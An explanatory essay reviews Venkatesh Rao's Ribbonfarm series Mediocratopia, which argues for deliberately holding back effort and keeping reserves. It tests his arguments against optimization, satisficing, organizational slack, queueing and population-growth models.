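# Venkatesh Rao's Mediocratopia: the case for deliberate mediocrity

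## The essays and what Rao means by mediocrity

*Mediocratopia* is a series of thirteen short essays that the writer and consultant Venkatesh Rao published on his blog, Ribbonfarm, between February 2019 and February 2024. In it he defends mediocrity, by which he means a habit of deliberately doing less than one's best, rather than poor work. The purpose is to keep some effort and ability in reserve for situations nobody can foresee. He thinks people, organizations and species that hold back this way tend to outlast those that put everything into getting the best result.

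Rao has doctoral training in engineering. In *Interview with Venkatesh Rao*, Troy Conrad Therrien introduces him as a management consultant whom technology executives seek out as a coach. Rao started the blog Ribbonfarm in July 2007 and left a job at Xerox in March 2011 to work for himself, according to Ribbonfarm's *History*. He named the blog after the ribbon farms of eighteenth-century Detroit, long strips of land each with a short river frontage, because he hoped for a similarly thin slice of the web's attention. When he retired the blog in November 2024, it had 1,133 posts, some by guests, and the site has been a static archive since April 2026. Rao now writes a newsletter, Contraptions, and was still posting to it in November 2026.

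Rao published nine of the series' thirteen parts in 2019, the first on 8 February and the ninth on 13 November. After a gap of twenty months, part 10 of *Mediocratopia* (2021) appeared on 29 July 2021, followed by part 11 (2021) on 20 September and part 12 (2021) on 20 October. Part 13 (2024) appeared on 14 February 2024, and Rao opened it by admitting that he had meant to write it earlier and forgot. At the end of 2021, in Ribbonfarm's annual roundup (2021), he thought the series might be turning into a book, and enjoyed that it dismayed the many readers who cared about excellence. His survey of his books and projects two years later, *2023 Ribbonfarm Extended Universe Roundup* (2023), does not mention such a book.

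### Where the idea came from

Rao had been writing about the theme for ten years by then, and part 1 of *Mediocratopia* names the earlier essays. "The Gervais Principle" (October 2009), a theory of management drawn from the sitcom *The Office*, argued that doing the minimum can be a clear-sighted choice. In its account, the people at the bottom of a company slack knowingly, those who reach the top feign incompetence when it suits them, and only the "Clueless" in the middle believe in excellence. "The Premium Mediocre Life of Maya Millennial" (August 2017) argued that the economy rewards mediocre things that have a veneer of excellence, and that this is good; Courier's *My hit rate is good but not great* gives truffle oil and extra-legroom seats in economy class as examples. *Survival of the Mediocre Mediocre* (April 2018) started from the question of how humans might hold their own among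 intelligent machines, and used mediocrity to explain more generally how things survive in a changing environment. *Why We Slouch* (December 2018) added the posture of someone who could sit up, knows it, and chooses not to.

Rao's idea of mediocrity changes across these essays. In 2009 its reward is an easier job or a promotion. In 2017 the word means almost the opposite of what it means later, because a premium mediocre product looks better than it is, whereas the mediocre person of the later essays performs worse than they could. Rao first connects holding back with lasting a long time in 2018, so the two essays from that year are the real source of the series. The older two contribute a vocabulary and a dislike of striving.

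### An attitude, with middling results as a side effect

In part 1, Rao defines mediocrity as "optimization resistance and withheld reserves". To optimize is to change something step by step until some stated measure is as good as it can get, as when a shop cuts staff until the cost of each sale stops falling. Someone who resists optimization stops well short of that point. The reserves are the time, money, energy, or skill they leave unused by stopping.

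In ordinary speech, "mediocre" means roughly average on some scale and is usually an insult. Rao's example is a remark that Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, supposedly made in a company cafeteria. Turing said he didn't want to build a powerful brain, only a mediocre one, something like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. Rao thinks that using the word to rank someone's intelligence, as Turing does here, gets the concept wrong. In the 2018 essay, he calls mediocrity an attitude towards performance in general that happens to produce middling results on any particular scale.

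Suppose two people each run ten kilometres in fifty minutes, but one collapses at the line and the other could have finished in forty-two. Both are mediocre runners in the ordinary sense. Only the second is mediocre in Rao's sense, because the first is striving for excellence but isn't very fast. It follows, though Rao does not put it this way, that nobody can tell from a result alone whether someone is mediocre. They would also have to know what the person was capable of and whether they chose to hold back.

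This makes Rao's favourite illustration an awkward fit. He says the excellent dinosaurs were the big predators, which died out after the asteroid struck, while unimpressive mid-sized ones with a crude ability to glide survived and evolved into birds. Gliding had been a minor trait that became valuable when the world changed. But the gliding dinosaurs had no attitude towards performance and did not choose to hold back, as Rao half concedes when he adds that no foresight was involved. He is therefore using "mediocrity" to mean both a choice that a person makes and a spare feature that an animal or an organization happens to have. Evolution can provide evidence about spare features, but not about whether the deliberate restraint that the series recommends is beneficial.

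Rao also distinguishes mediocrity from bad quality. In part 12, he argues that when customers complain of mediocre service, the business is usually optimizing hard for something else, most often the owners' costs. He calls this "Somebody Else's Optimality". An airline that squeezes its seats together to sell more tickets is not mediocre in his sense, because real mediocrity leaves slack on every side, including the side that matters most to whoever is in charge. His example is someone who has the intelligence and time to get a better deal on a job or a purchase but doesn't.

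Rao also found some support in the history of the word. Eric Platon had shared a picture of two French books on mediocrity and commented that before the Renaissance the term was not an insult and covered compromise, balance of mood, and intermediate positions in politics and religion. In part 13, Rao welcomed this and compared the older sense to the Buddhist middle path. A remark about a back cover is thin evidence, and the older sense isn't quite Rao's, since a moderate may work as hard as possible to stay between two extremes.

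### Finite and infinite games

Rao's definition depends on a distinction that James Carse, a scholar of religion, makes in *Finite and Infinite Games* between games people play to win and games they play to keep playing. If two friends play chess every Thursday, each match is a finite game, with agreed rules and a winner at the end. Their weekly habit of playing is an infinite game, which nobody can win and which fails only if they stop. A player who gloats and enforces every rule to the letter may win more matches, but the other may stop coming.

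Rao associates mediocrity with the Thursdays. If the goal is to keep playing under unpredictable conditions, perfecting one's play for the present match is always premature, because the next match may be a different game. He treats evolution as the model case and stresses that an infinite player need not be trying to beat anyone. Carse reserved the word "evil" for attempts to end other people's play regardless of the rules.

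Rao illustrates the idea with an episode of *Star Trek* in which the android Data plays the galaxy's best player of a game called Strategema. Data loses the first match, then prolongs the rematch until his opponent gives up in frustration. This may not be a good example, since Data is still absorbed in this one match and Rao counts the outcome as a win. Rao then draws a better comparison, using Henry Kissinger's observation that a conventional army loses if it does not win, while a guerrilla force wins if it does not lose. The guerrillas can give up any particular town because their aim is to still be there next year.

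In part 6, dated 16 July 2019 and included in full on the collected *Mediocratopia* page, Rao summed this up as "non-attachment to finite games". Someone who isn't attached to a game is free to turn down both winning and losing it. People are usually able to do this when they see a way to carry on that doesn't depend on the score. For example, a researcher who already has another problem in mind can let a rival publish first. Rao thinks this explains why the word "mediocrity" carries contempt. To teammates who care about the match, a person who won't give everything looks like a coward, a traitor or someone who choked.

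But anybody who has just lost can claim never to have been attached, and part 6 offers no way of telling whether the claim is true. The definition in part 1 suggests asking whether the person had anything left and what they then did with it. Rao calls mediocrity a leap of faith that there is more to life than whatever is going on at the moment, and he says that whichever hill you are on, it's probably not the one to die on. For most contests in most lives he is surely right. By 2021 he was naming exceptions. In part 11 he grants that pilots and surgeons cannot let their standards fall below a very high minimum when other people's lives are at stake, but he suggests they could work fewer hours for less pay. This seems a sensible amendment, since it puts the slack in the surgeon's week rather than in the operation, but it also means that the surgeon is fully attached to the finite game while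 it lasts.

### A world of good-enough parts

The title joins "mediocracy" to "utopia". In part 1, Rao describes mediocratopia as a long-lived world whose parts, especially the human ones, are merely good enough. He says we could get there if we stopped hustling so much. His tone is joking (he promises to "thought-leader humanity" on the way), but this claim about society is much bigger than his claim about individuals. One person can keep something in reserve while everyone else works at full effort, but it takes a separate argument to show why a whole society should make room for such people.

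Rao had already made a case for mediocrity in *Design for Mediocrity* (2019), a Twitter thread posted on 21 January, eighteen days before part 1. He begins by arguing that a society that values only the exceptional would end up with superhumans at the top, robots in the middle, and at the bottom a class of people who tried to be exceptional, failed and broke down. He then gives two answers to the optimistic reply that everyone might be exceptional, as in Lake Wobegon, the fictional town where all the children are above average.

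Rao first argues that this conflicts with regression to the mean, the tendency of people with an extreme result on one occasion to land nearer the average on the next. The argument fails as stated, because regression concerns repeated measurements and doesn't limit how many people can be above average. If nine people score 10 and one scores 0, the average is 9, and nine out of ten are above it. But no more than half can be above the median, the score of the person in the middle. A Lake Wobegon with a few people far behind is possible, and Rao says this is the version he is rejecting.

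The second answer is better. Rao accepts that people could all excel if there were enough different things to excel at. If abilities were independent of each other, a person's chance of being in the top 1 per cent at something would be about 10 per cent with ten activities, 63 per cent with a hundred and 95 per cent with three hundred. (Real abilities tend to go together, so the true figures would rise more slowly.) But Rao says people do not spread out like this, because they want company and would rather be average at something others share than the best at something nobody else does. He says he writes partly for the company, and accepts being mostly mediocre at it. When people gather, they compare themselves with each other, and most will find that they are ordinary.

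If so, a decent society needs ways of living that large numbers of ordinary people can manage. Rao calls mediocrity the safety net of the psyche, and he describes progress as reducing the number of special traits an activity demands. A camera that sets its own focus and exposure, for example, demands fewer of them from a photographer. He advises anyone who wants to improve the world to redesign a job that used to require a genius so that "a half-engaged slacker can phone in" the work. He credits capitalism with doing this far better than socialism, as long as its admirers do not start to believe in a master class of the talented.

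The thread has one piece of evidence for the harm that follows when a society withdraws the safety net. Rao says that Seattle, where he was living at the time, was squeezing mediocrity hard, and that there were more homeless people on its streets, in a worse mental state. He gives no figures and doesn't compare Seattle with a city that was kinder to ordinary people. Rising rents would also put more people on the street, regardless of attitudes toward average talent. Rao does say that mental illness and drug use were a bigger problem than poverty, but this too is an impression. The wish for company is plausible and the dystopia is worth worrying about, but Rao gives almost no evidence that contempt for the ordinary drives people to breakdown.

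In the thread, Rao also uses "mediocrity" mainly in the sense he rejects elsewhere. He wants to protect average people, many of whom may be trying as hard as they can. Making room for average results is a different policy from encouraging people to hold back. The two overlap in the case of the half-engaged slacker, whose job takes only half of their attention and leaves the rest free. But undemanding jobs may not pay enough to live on, and employers may demand the rest of that attention too.

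Readers saw this quickly. Under part 1, a commenter named Lori wrote that any job with dignity now went to the top 1 per cent of talent, and that everyone else had to settle for servile work and act grateful. Rao replied that whatever is worth aspiring to is worth aspiring to with plenty of slack, and that a person who feels demeaned by such work is looking to others for a reason to live. This may be good advice about self-respect, but it doesn't address wages. Rao did not answer Stefano Zorzi, who had asked two days before he replied to Lori whether mediocrity might become a luxury good or an excuse for shutting a whole group of people out of influence.

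The objection came up again in 2021, when Ravi Daithankar argued under part 11 that a person can safely be mediocre at most things only after becoming really good at one, and that Rao's own clear thinking supported the rest of his life. Rao replied that this missed the fundamental idea. About 90 per cent of people, he wrote, coast along without trying to excel at anything, and the pursuit of excellence is "something of an industrial age religion". He gave no source for the figure. Even if it is right, it shows only that most people don't strive, and someone who coasts may have no savings or unused skill to fall back on. Daithankar had been asking what happens to that person when an employer or landlord holds them to a standard they didn't choose.

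## How Rao's mediocrity differs from optimizing and from settling for good enough

Rao distinguishes holding back from optimizing over a longer period and from doing the minimum under a grander name. He argues against optimization in part 4, from April 2019, contrasting it with "mediocritization", his word for continuing to improve while moving to a new problem before getting stuck at a best point.

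### The argument from slopes

Rao's picture of optimization is gradient descent, a method computers use to find the lowest value of some quantity, such as cost or error. It works like a walker in thick fog looking for the lowest ground. She feels which way the ground falls most steeply, takes a step that way, and feels again. The gradient is the slope under her feet. At the bottom of a valley it is zero, so no direction is better than any other and the method gives her no next step. (Someone looking for the highest hill has the same trouble at the top.)

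This is a problem if she is in a small valley and a deeper one lies beyond the ridge. Every step out leads uphill at first, so she can leave only by moving at random. Programs that search this way often start with big random jumps and shrink them over time, as it becomes more likely that they have already found the deepest valley. The plan for shrinking the jumps is called an annealing schedule. Rao would rather avoid the random movement by never going to the bottom. On a slope, the ground differs by direction, so the walker can always use those differences to decide where to go.

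A simple formula shows how much of this is true. Let f(x) = (x − a)², where x is the walker's position, a is the position of the lowest point, and f is her height above it. The slope is 2(x − a). If a = 0 and she stands at x = 0, the slope is 0 and gives her no direction to follow, but she doesn't need one because every other position is worse. Now suppose the world changes and a moves to 1. As soon as it does, the slope where she stands becomes 2(0 − 1) = −2. The ground now falls as x increases, so she has a direction to follow again.

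A reader called Josh W made much the same objection in a comment on part 4. Josh W argued that if the goal changes, the slope comes back by itself, and if the goal stays the same, the mediocritizer is just avoiding the right answer, like someone who veers away from a correct jigsaw and tries to fit pieces of land into the sky.

Staying on the slope can also leave someone worse off. Suppose a mediocritizer stops at x = 0.5 while an optimizer goes all the way to 0. As long as a = 0, the mediocritizer is 0.25 above the lowest point and the optimizer is at it. If a then jumps to 1, the mediocritizer is still at 0.25 and the optimizer is at 1, so the mediocritizer does better. But if a jumps to −1, the mediocritizer is at 2.25 and the optimizer is again at 1. If the two jumps are equally likely, the mediocritizer averages 1.25 afterwards, against 1 for the optimizer, and so does worse before the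 change and, on average, after it. Staying on the slope helps only if the lowest point moves toward the mediocritizer's side, and Rao doesn't claim that mediocre people can foresee which way it will move.

So the argument also has to assume that reaching the bottom makes it difficult or impossible to move later. A factory that sold its spare machines to minimize costs may know how it should respond when demand changes, but be unable to do so. The formula leaves this out because it lets x move as freely from the bottom as from anywhere else. Rao's reserves could fill this gap, but the slopes alone don't show that they do.

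Rao might reply that the formula is too narrow. In part 6 he says that his idea only sounds like advice to avoid local optima, the valleys that aren't the deepest. He means that new things to care about keep turning up, and that people's notions of what is useful change with them. In the formula, this amounts to adding y, a quantity the walker hadn't been measuring, making her height x² + (y − 3)². At x = 0 and y = 0, the slope along x is zero but the slope along y is −6. If she tracks only x, she will think she has reached the bottom, although she could still descend by increasing y.

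This version is much more convincing, but it isn't a reason to stop short of perfecting x. Someone who has perfected x has as much to gain from a step along y as someone who has half-perfected it, provided both look in that direction.

### Levelling up

In part 3, Rao applies the idea to skill. He assumes that learning follows an S-curve, with slow progress at first, then fast, then slow again as the learner nears the limit of the current approach. He advises starting to look for a harder level at around the 60 per cent point, before returns diminish. Onlookers then mistake an ordinary performance at level 4 for a one-in-a-hundred performance at level 3. The skier Vince Poscente, for example, claims he won mainly because he practised at a level above the one he competed at, and so had effort to spare.

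In part 10, Rao gives the example of writing short stories. Your first takes ten days, the second five, the third two and a half, and the fourth one and a quarter. Each halving saves half as much time as the last one did. Before long you are limited mainly by typing speed, and nobody cares whether a story took six hours or three. So you try writing better characters or adding illustrations, and you are back at ten days on a new level. Rao thinks two numbers describe a person's aptitude, namely how quickly they improve within a level and how many rounds they put in before changing levels. He adds that changing levels takes imagination and taste as well as talent, because people get stuck when they can't see another level to move to.

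He says that someone who keeps doing this can progress at a roughly steady rate. The steadiness comes partly from how he draws the graph, which gives each level its own percentage scale and stacks the scales. The four stories together take 18.75 days. If every level takes that long and counts for the same amount, the overall trend has to be a straight line. Whether to move on depends on what the stories are for. A writer who stayed at a day and a quarter per story could finish fifteen in the time it takes to write four on the new level. If a magazine pays by the story and its readers don't mind thin characters, the writer should probably stay on the old level.

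Some activities also have few new levels to move to. In a comment on part 10, a reader called Jack pointed out that a 100-metre sprinter who can start fast, run fast and keep going has little left to do except chase hundredths of a second. Another reader, a classical musician, supported Rao, saying that students who tried to become the best violinists possible often did worse than those who wanted to be great musicians. Both may be right, since musicians have much more room than sprinters to change what they are trying to do.

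Rao's evidence comes from "The Mundanity of Excellence" (1989), in which the sociologist Daniel Chambliss asked what separates Olympic swimmers from the rest. In the early 1980s, Chambliss spent time with swimmers at several levels, watched them train and compete, and interviewed about 120 swimmers and coaches. He found that the best swimmers differed from the others in kind. They used different techniques, kept stricter habits and enjoyed parts of training that others found dull. Doing more of the same training did not help swimmers reach a higher level. They usually got there by changing how they swam and trained, often after joining a new team or coach.

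This supports Rao's claim about discrete changes of level, but not his conclusion that Olympic athletes "get where they get by mediocratizing rather than optimizing". One of Chambliss's examples is Mary T. Meagher, who decided as a young teenager to go for a world record. She started arriving at practice on time, and she made every turn in training by the competition rules, touching the wall with both hands, when most swimmers didn't bother. Chambliss thought that excellence consisted of dozens of small things like this, done correctly every time until they became habits, which is close to the opposite of holding back. He also didn't test whether swimmers do better by leaving a level at 60 per cent than at 90.

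Levelling up and holding back are therefore separate pieces of advice, although Rao treats them as one. Meagher changed levels and held back very little. Rao's friend Jason Ho, another example in part 4, trained hard, came second in an amateur bodybuilding competition, and then took up newer challenges without trying for first place. He stopped short of the top, but apparently not for lack of effort. Rao's most useful example is his own "+1" habit as a graduate student. He worried that somebody would publish his research before he did, so for each problem he worked on, he wrote down the one he would turn to if that happened. This takes a few minutes and doesn't stop anyone from working as hard as possible on the current problem.

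### Trying less against Tiger Woods

Rao's remaining example in part 4 does involve less effort. He cites a paper by the economist Jennifer Brown for the finding that when Tiger Woods dominated golf, his closest competitors played about a stroke worse. Rao says there was apparently no point in trying too hard.

In "Quitters Never Win" (2011), Brown compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments that Woods entered with their scores in tournaments he missed. When Woods played, the others took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and about 0.8 more over the whole tournament. The effect was larger when he was playing well. Brown attributed it to golf's rank-based prizes, because extra effort earns the others less when one player will almost certainly win. Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman later argued that her statistical design was faulty, and they found no such effect using their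 own. Rao's example therefore depends on a disputed result.

Even if Brown is right, this may not be mediocrity in Rao's sense. A golfer who tries less because extra effort would win less prize money is optimizing. It would be mediocrity if the golfer were saving energy for something else, such as next week's tournament or a longer career. Scores can't show what a player did with any saved energy, or whether the player chose to ease off or was nervous. Rao's point is that the rivals kept playing, but they would have done so anyway, because losing to Woods did not end anyone's career.

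### Good enough by whose standard

Rao distinguishes mediocrity from satisficing as well as from optimizing. Satisficing is the term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s for taking the first option that meets a set standard. Someone selling a house might decide to accept the first offer above £300,000 rather than wait for the highest. In *Survival of the Mediocre Mediocre*, Rao argues that satisficing is still a way of playing a finite game. The satisficer accepts the rules, can tell whether an option meets them, and does just enough to avoid disqualification.

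A mediocre player is careless about the rules themselves. Rao imagines a game of tennis where nobody is strict about the one-bounce rule. The player does whatever comes easily, satisfying some constraints and violating others. When a violation has consequences, the player adjusts, and so learns which rules anyone enforces. Rao calls this satisficing the laws of the territory rather than the laws of the map.

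Rao's main example is how restaurants serve him as a strict vegetarian. He finds that mediocre ones know what "vegetarian" means but break the rule where customers won't notice. They leave out the slice of meat, because he would certainly complain about it, but put chicken stock in the soup, because he probably couldn't taste it. A good restaurant would meet his actual requirements in good faith and correct its mistakes, and an excellent one would think of things he didn't know he wanted.

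But a satisficer who is unsure which constraints matter would do the same. Suppose a cook accepts a dish as long as no more than one vegetarian in ten sends it back. If nearly all of them notice meat in a sandwich but only one in twenty notices chicken stock, the cook removes the meat and keeps the stock. Rao almost concedes this when he says you could describe mediocrity as satisficing against the constraints you expect others to enforce, though he objects that this makes it sound "way too deliberate". Yet he also says the mediocre restaurant makes an educated guess about what customers will complain about, which is fairly deliberate.

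The remaining difference is in how people learn. A careless cook may discover that nobody minds a missing garnish, which a cook who follows the recipe would never find out. This is a real advantage when mistakes do little harm, but it is dangerous when a mistake could trigger a nut allergy. People who learn this way also discover only the faults that others can detect and punish, so they miss any harm that the customer never notices, as in Rao's own soup example.

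Rao has a better argument against Simon in the same essay, where he separates "soft" from "hard" mediocrity. Chess and assembly-line work are soft cases, because excellent play and error-free work both have clear meanings and a person can fall between them. In hard cases, such as the work of an account executive or a television producer, he thinks the domain is too messy for either to have a clear meaning, so there is no standard to satisfice. Still, a producer can decide what would be good enough for this programme and stop there. Simon allowed for standards like this, which people raise when good options are easy to find and lower when they are not.

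In part 11, from September 2021, Rao also recommends lowering one's standards. Under stress, he says, the same behaviour takes more effort and may bring less reward. Trying harder works for a while if you have the energy. Otherwise you can keep the behaviour but do it less well, which gives you time to decide what to change. A tired parent makes worse sandwiches, but everybody still eats. Rao compares this to knocking down part of a fence whose purpose you don't fully understand, because the fence still does some of its job and you can now get through it. This doesn't work for everything. An award-winning poet gains nothing by writing bad verse, and Rao thinks the only remedy in such cases is to stop for a while.

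This is good advice, and it is very close to Simon's satisficing with an adjustable standard. It also conflicts with part 4. Rao admits that standards may keep falling, and that lower standards make it easier to stay in a rut. If mediocritization means never getting stuck, lowering standards can't always be an example of it. For everyday practice, Rao also recommends the comic hero in part 2, such as Terry Pratchett's cowardly wizard Rincewind, who gets by on 60 per cent effort and survives long enough to get lucky. In part 7 the right pace for a mediocre life is an amble, and in part 8 mediocrity means not finishing things just to finish them.

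The restaurant example also conflicts with Rao's later writing. Part 12 requires slack on every side, so a kitchen that uses chicken stock to save money isn't mediocre by that test. It would have to be careless about its profits as well, perhaps by serving portions that are too large or forgetting to charge for drinks. Rao also rejects the reply that bad service is bad for business in the long run. A company may not need its customers to return if it sells a fad or has an endless supply of new ones, and the 2018 restaurant could be in either position.

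### Is mediocrity just better optimization?

In a comment on part 13, a reader named Stefan Lesser suggested that Rao was objecting only to a bad kind of optimization, in which people maximize one thing and have to ignore everything else. Balancing many things, often conflicting ones, takes account of the whole situation. If mediocrity is this kind of balance, Lesser wrote, then mediocritization is "the only true form of optimization".

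Rao referred Lesser back to part 4 and said he was making a deeper distinction that combining several goals into a weighted score wouldn't remove. He is right about the mathematics. A weighted score still has a best point, where the slope is zero, and someone who settles there has stopped moving, just like someone who maximized one thing. But Rao had encouraged Lesser's reading in the essay itself by arguing that extremes let people stop thinking. If a setting is at 0 or 1, you can forget that it has values in between, whereas at 0.534 you have to consider the whole range. This doesn't separate mediocrity from optimization, because the best value may well be 0.534, as it is when you minimize (x − 0.534)².

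Lesser could also have said that keeping reserves optimizes for a future nobody can predict. Rao had considered this in part 12 and thought it made the idea of optimality too broad to be useful. His complaint is reasonable, because calling every possible behaviour optimal doesn't help explain any of it. But in the same essay he says that mediocrity seems to help things last longer, and that people do try to maximize longevity. If so, a person who chose the amount of slack that gave the longest expected life would be optimizing in the ordinary sense, for a stated measure, and might behave exactly as Rao recommends.

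His answer to this is in the title of the 2018 essay. It isn't the mediocre who survive, Rao says, but the "mediocre mediocre", who don't try to be the best even at mediocrity. He illustrates this with a game he half remembers from Douglas Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas*. Three players each get a score in every round, and the middle score wins the round. The overall winner is the player whose number of wins is in the middle. These are the scores he gives:

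| Round | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Middle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Bob |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | Alice |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Alice |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Charlie |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 5 | Alice |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 | Charlie |

Rao gives round 3 to Bob and round 5 to Charlie, which makes Charlie the most mediocre player with three wins and Bob the overall winner with two. But Alice has the middle score in both of those rounds. She wins three rounds, Charlie two and Bob one, so Charlie is the overall winner. (Rao also speaks of the most average total score. The totals are 28 for Alice, 32 for Bob and 23 for Charlie, so by that rule Alice would win. Bob doesn't win either way.)

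The slip doesn't affect Rao's point that people can overdo holding back, like anything else. Someone who saves every spare hour for emergencies and never uses one has turned keeping reserves into another finite game. Rao's game does less to explain why the middle should be safe. He says the prize is perhaps the best chance of continuing to play, but he doesn't explain why coming second would provide it. If a contest eliminates whoever comes last, the leader is safer than the player in the middle.

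A player who understood the rules could also aim for the middle number of wins, but that would be optimizing for a more complicated target. Rao tries to avoid this problem by saying that people sag into mediocrity through indifference rather than aim at it. A commenter named Nick asked how anyone could live indifferently on purpose. Perhaps the practical answer is to choose a rough amount of slack and not fine-tune it, but that would be satisficing.

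## Reserves, and when they repay their cost

Holding back is worthwhile only if what you held back turns out to be useful. Rao discusses this in part 9 (November 2019), where he calls the reserves "fat" and argues that fat is what makes a mediocre thing good.

Rao thinks "quality" and "excellence" mean the same thing only when everybody knows what a thing is for, although people tend to use them as synonyms and so hear "quality mediocrity" as a contradiction. A racing bike is good if it is fast on a road. But if nobody knows what a thing will have to do next, a good one also has something in reserve for jobs that don't exist yet. Rao calls this "fitness-to-purposelessness".

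### Fat and contingency funds

Rao uses "fat" to mean the surplus that people accumulate in good times and put wherever there is room. He distinguishes it from contingency planning, which means sizing a reserve to a forecast, as when a shop expects one late delivery a month and keeps an extra week's stock to cover it. A commenter under part 9 gave the example of an odd-job man who buys tools whenever a big job pays well. He ends up with a varied set, and customers hire him when they aren't sure what they need. Rao describes fat as cheap insurance against "the failure of your current understanding of fitness".

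Rao sorts systems by how much fat and how much excellence they have. A company that has laid off everyone except the right people has excellence but no fat, while a bloated bureaucracy has fat but no excellence. The Trump administration of 2019 had neither, since in his view it struggled both to fill its posts and to find competent people for them. He calls all three low quality, and says that only a system with plenty of both is high quality. Later in the essay he admits that excellence and fat compete for resources, and recommends a rough balance. He describes this as "satisficing" on both counts, using a term he had rejected in 2018.

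Some of what Rao counts as fat isn't much of a reserve. He includes peacock tails, for example, but a peacock can't live off its tail when food is short. Rao himself says fat should work like a battery, and that we should ask how a system deposits it, withdraws it and turns it into something else. By this test, the odd-job man's tools are a poor reserve if he needs money for next month's rent.

Rao took part of the idea from Sarah Perry, another Ribbonfarm writer. In *Survival of the Mediocre Mediocre* he calls mediocrity a form of Perry's "deep laziness" and says its purpose is to conserve energy "for the indefinitely long haul". Perry's *Deep Laziness* (2018) is about building a life through small changes that preserve what already works, an idea she takes from the architect Christopher Alexander, and not about reserves. When winter made her dawn runs too cold, she tried warmer clothes,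 then afternoon runs and finally a treadmill, which kept enough of what she liked about running. She thinks habits improve this way partly because people strip out whatever is superfluous. Rao's fat consists largely of superfluous things, so he and Perry give opposite advice here.

### Keeping the fat somewhere else

The most useful part of Rao's essay is the question "Where is the fat stored?" A person with no body fat may be starving in a desert, or may be an athlete in training with a full fridge. Rao concludes that a system with no visible store is either about to fail or has a store outside the boundary you drew around it. The question is a good way to find a lean system's hidden dependencies, but the conclusion is a poor theory because no evidence could count against it. Whenever a lean system survives, Rao can say it must have a store somewhere else. To test the theory fairly, one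 would have to name the store beforehand and see whether the system fails without it.

Another commenter objected that if you can store fat in a fridge, you don't need to carry any on your body. Apple's $245 billion in the bank left it both lean and safe, while a bureaucracy with its resources spread around inside uses them inefficiently every day. Internal fat can also be hard to use in an emergency, since a fat man is worse at outrunning a volcano. The commenter thought carrying fat was better only if you couldn't rely on getting to fat stored outside.

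This seems right, but the store also has to be available on the day you need it. A company that plans to borrow in an emergency may find that the same emergency has stopped banks from lending. The store may also belong to someone with other interests. The commenter who mentioned the odd-job man suggested that governments can look lean because they have moved their fat to large contractors, and that they then look naive and exploited.

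### Idle time at work

Michael OConnor, a reader, pointed out in a comment on part 9 that Rao's idea resembles the older management idea of slack, which means time, money or capacity not committed to a current use. Tom DeMarco's *Slack* (2001) argues that very efficient companies respond slowly because they have no freedom left to change. One of his remedies is to hire an assistant so that expensive staff spend less time at the photocopier. He writes that "the principal resource needed for invention is slack". Rao doesn't mention the book in part 9 or show any sign there of having drawn on it.

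Full workloads also slow down ordinary work. Suppose one clerk handles requests that arrive at random and take an hour on average, some much less and some much more. If the clerk is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the standard model of a single-server queue gives an average wait of ρ/(1 − ρ) hours before the clerk starts on a request. This is 4 hours if the clerk is busy 80 per cent of the time, 9 hours at 90 per cent and 19 hours at 95 per cent. Going from 90 to 95 per cent gets about 6 per cent more work done but more than doubles the wait.

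This happens because the clerk can't use a quiet hour to serve people who haven't arrived yet, and a clerk with few quiet hours takes a long time to clear the backlog from a busy morning. If requests came exactly an hour apart and each took exactly an hour, the clerk could work without a break and nobody would wait. Idle time is needed because requests are irregular, and it is clearly worth its cost whenever people mind waiting. But a manager who knows the formula can weigh the cost of an idle clerk against the harm of delays and choose the best amount of idle time. Rao would call this earmarking, so the queue is a good argument for slack but only indirectly an argument for fat.

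In 2017, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defined slack more broadly, as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. One of his examples of someone without slack is Rao's Maya Millennial, who has to spend all her time and money on looking successful. *another look at slack* defends this definition and lists three ways to stop a constraint from binding: remove it, build up a buffer against it, or find a way around it. A law against sleeping under bridges, for example, applies to everyone but doesn't bind people who own houses.

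This improves on Rao's question about where the fat is by adding the question of which constraint the fat would loosen. A factory with a warehouse full of spare parts and only one engineer who can fit them has plenty of fat but little slack. Removing a constraint can also reduce people's slack. If a firm drops its ban on weekend work, employees who want a promotion may have to give up their weekends.

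### A bet on bad years

Rao argues more broadly that mediocrity helps things last. In a comment on *Survival of the Mediocre Mediocre*, a reader called Jay described this as a gamble that the environment will change. Jay argued that in a stable environment, mediocrity's inefficiency would hurt more than its adaptability would help.

Suppose a specialist species multiplies its numbers by 1.2 in a good year and 0.3 in a bad one, while a generalist multiplies its numbers by 1.1 and 0.9. The specialist gains about 9 per cent on the generalist in each good year (1.2/1.1) but falls behind by a factor of 3 in each bad year (0.9/0.3), so one bad year cancels the gains from between twelve and thirteen good ones. If p is the share of bad years, the generalist grows faster in the long run when 3^p is greater than (1.2/1.1)^(1 − p), which happens when p is above about 7 per cent.

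Populations grow by multiplication, so one terrible year reduces the population in every later year. If 10 per cent of years are bad, the specialist grows by about 4.5 per cent a year over a long period and the generalist by about 7.8 per cent. Simple averages would wrongly favour the specialist, whose average multiplier is 1.11 compared with the generalist's 1.08.

A specialist could also protect itself with a reserve. A plant, for example, could leave some of its seeds dormant in the soil, where they neither multiply nor die. With 10 per cent bad years, keeping a fifth of the seeds dormant every year raises the plant's long-run growth from 4.5 to 5.3 per cent. Keeping half of them dormant lowers it to 4.4 per cent, slightly worse than keeping none. A reserve can easily be too big, and you can find the right size only if you know the odds, whereas Rao's fat is meant for situations where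 you don't know them.

The generalist's bigger difficulty is surviving until the bad year comes. After 20 good years in a row, the specialist is ahead by a factor of about 5.7, and it would take two bad years to put the generalist in front. Another commenter, Blissex, objected that specialists would wipe out the generalists before change wiped out the specialists. Suppose both live on an island with room for 1,000 animals and start with 500 each. After 20 good years about 150 generalists are left, and after 80 less than one is.

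Eighty good years in a row are very unlikely if one year in ten is bad, but normal if the disaster comes once in a million years, like the asteroid in Rao's favourite example. If the asteroid kills every specialist, the generalist does better in the long run however rare asteroids are, but only if there is still a generalist on the island when one hits. So a reserve that is a disadvantage in good years is least likely to survive competition when the disaster it guards against is rarest.

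The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tells a similar story in *Studies On Slack* (2020), where he credits Mowshowitz with the concept. He imagines a planet where a solar flare kills all unshielded animals once an eon, and where an animal needs 1 per cent more food to have a shield. If this means 1 per cent fewer offspring, shielded animals that start as half the population will be about one in 23,000 after a thousand generations. When the flare comes, nearly everything dies. All the animals would be better off with shields, but between flares the unshielded ones outbreed the shielded ones.

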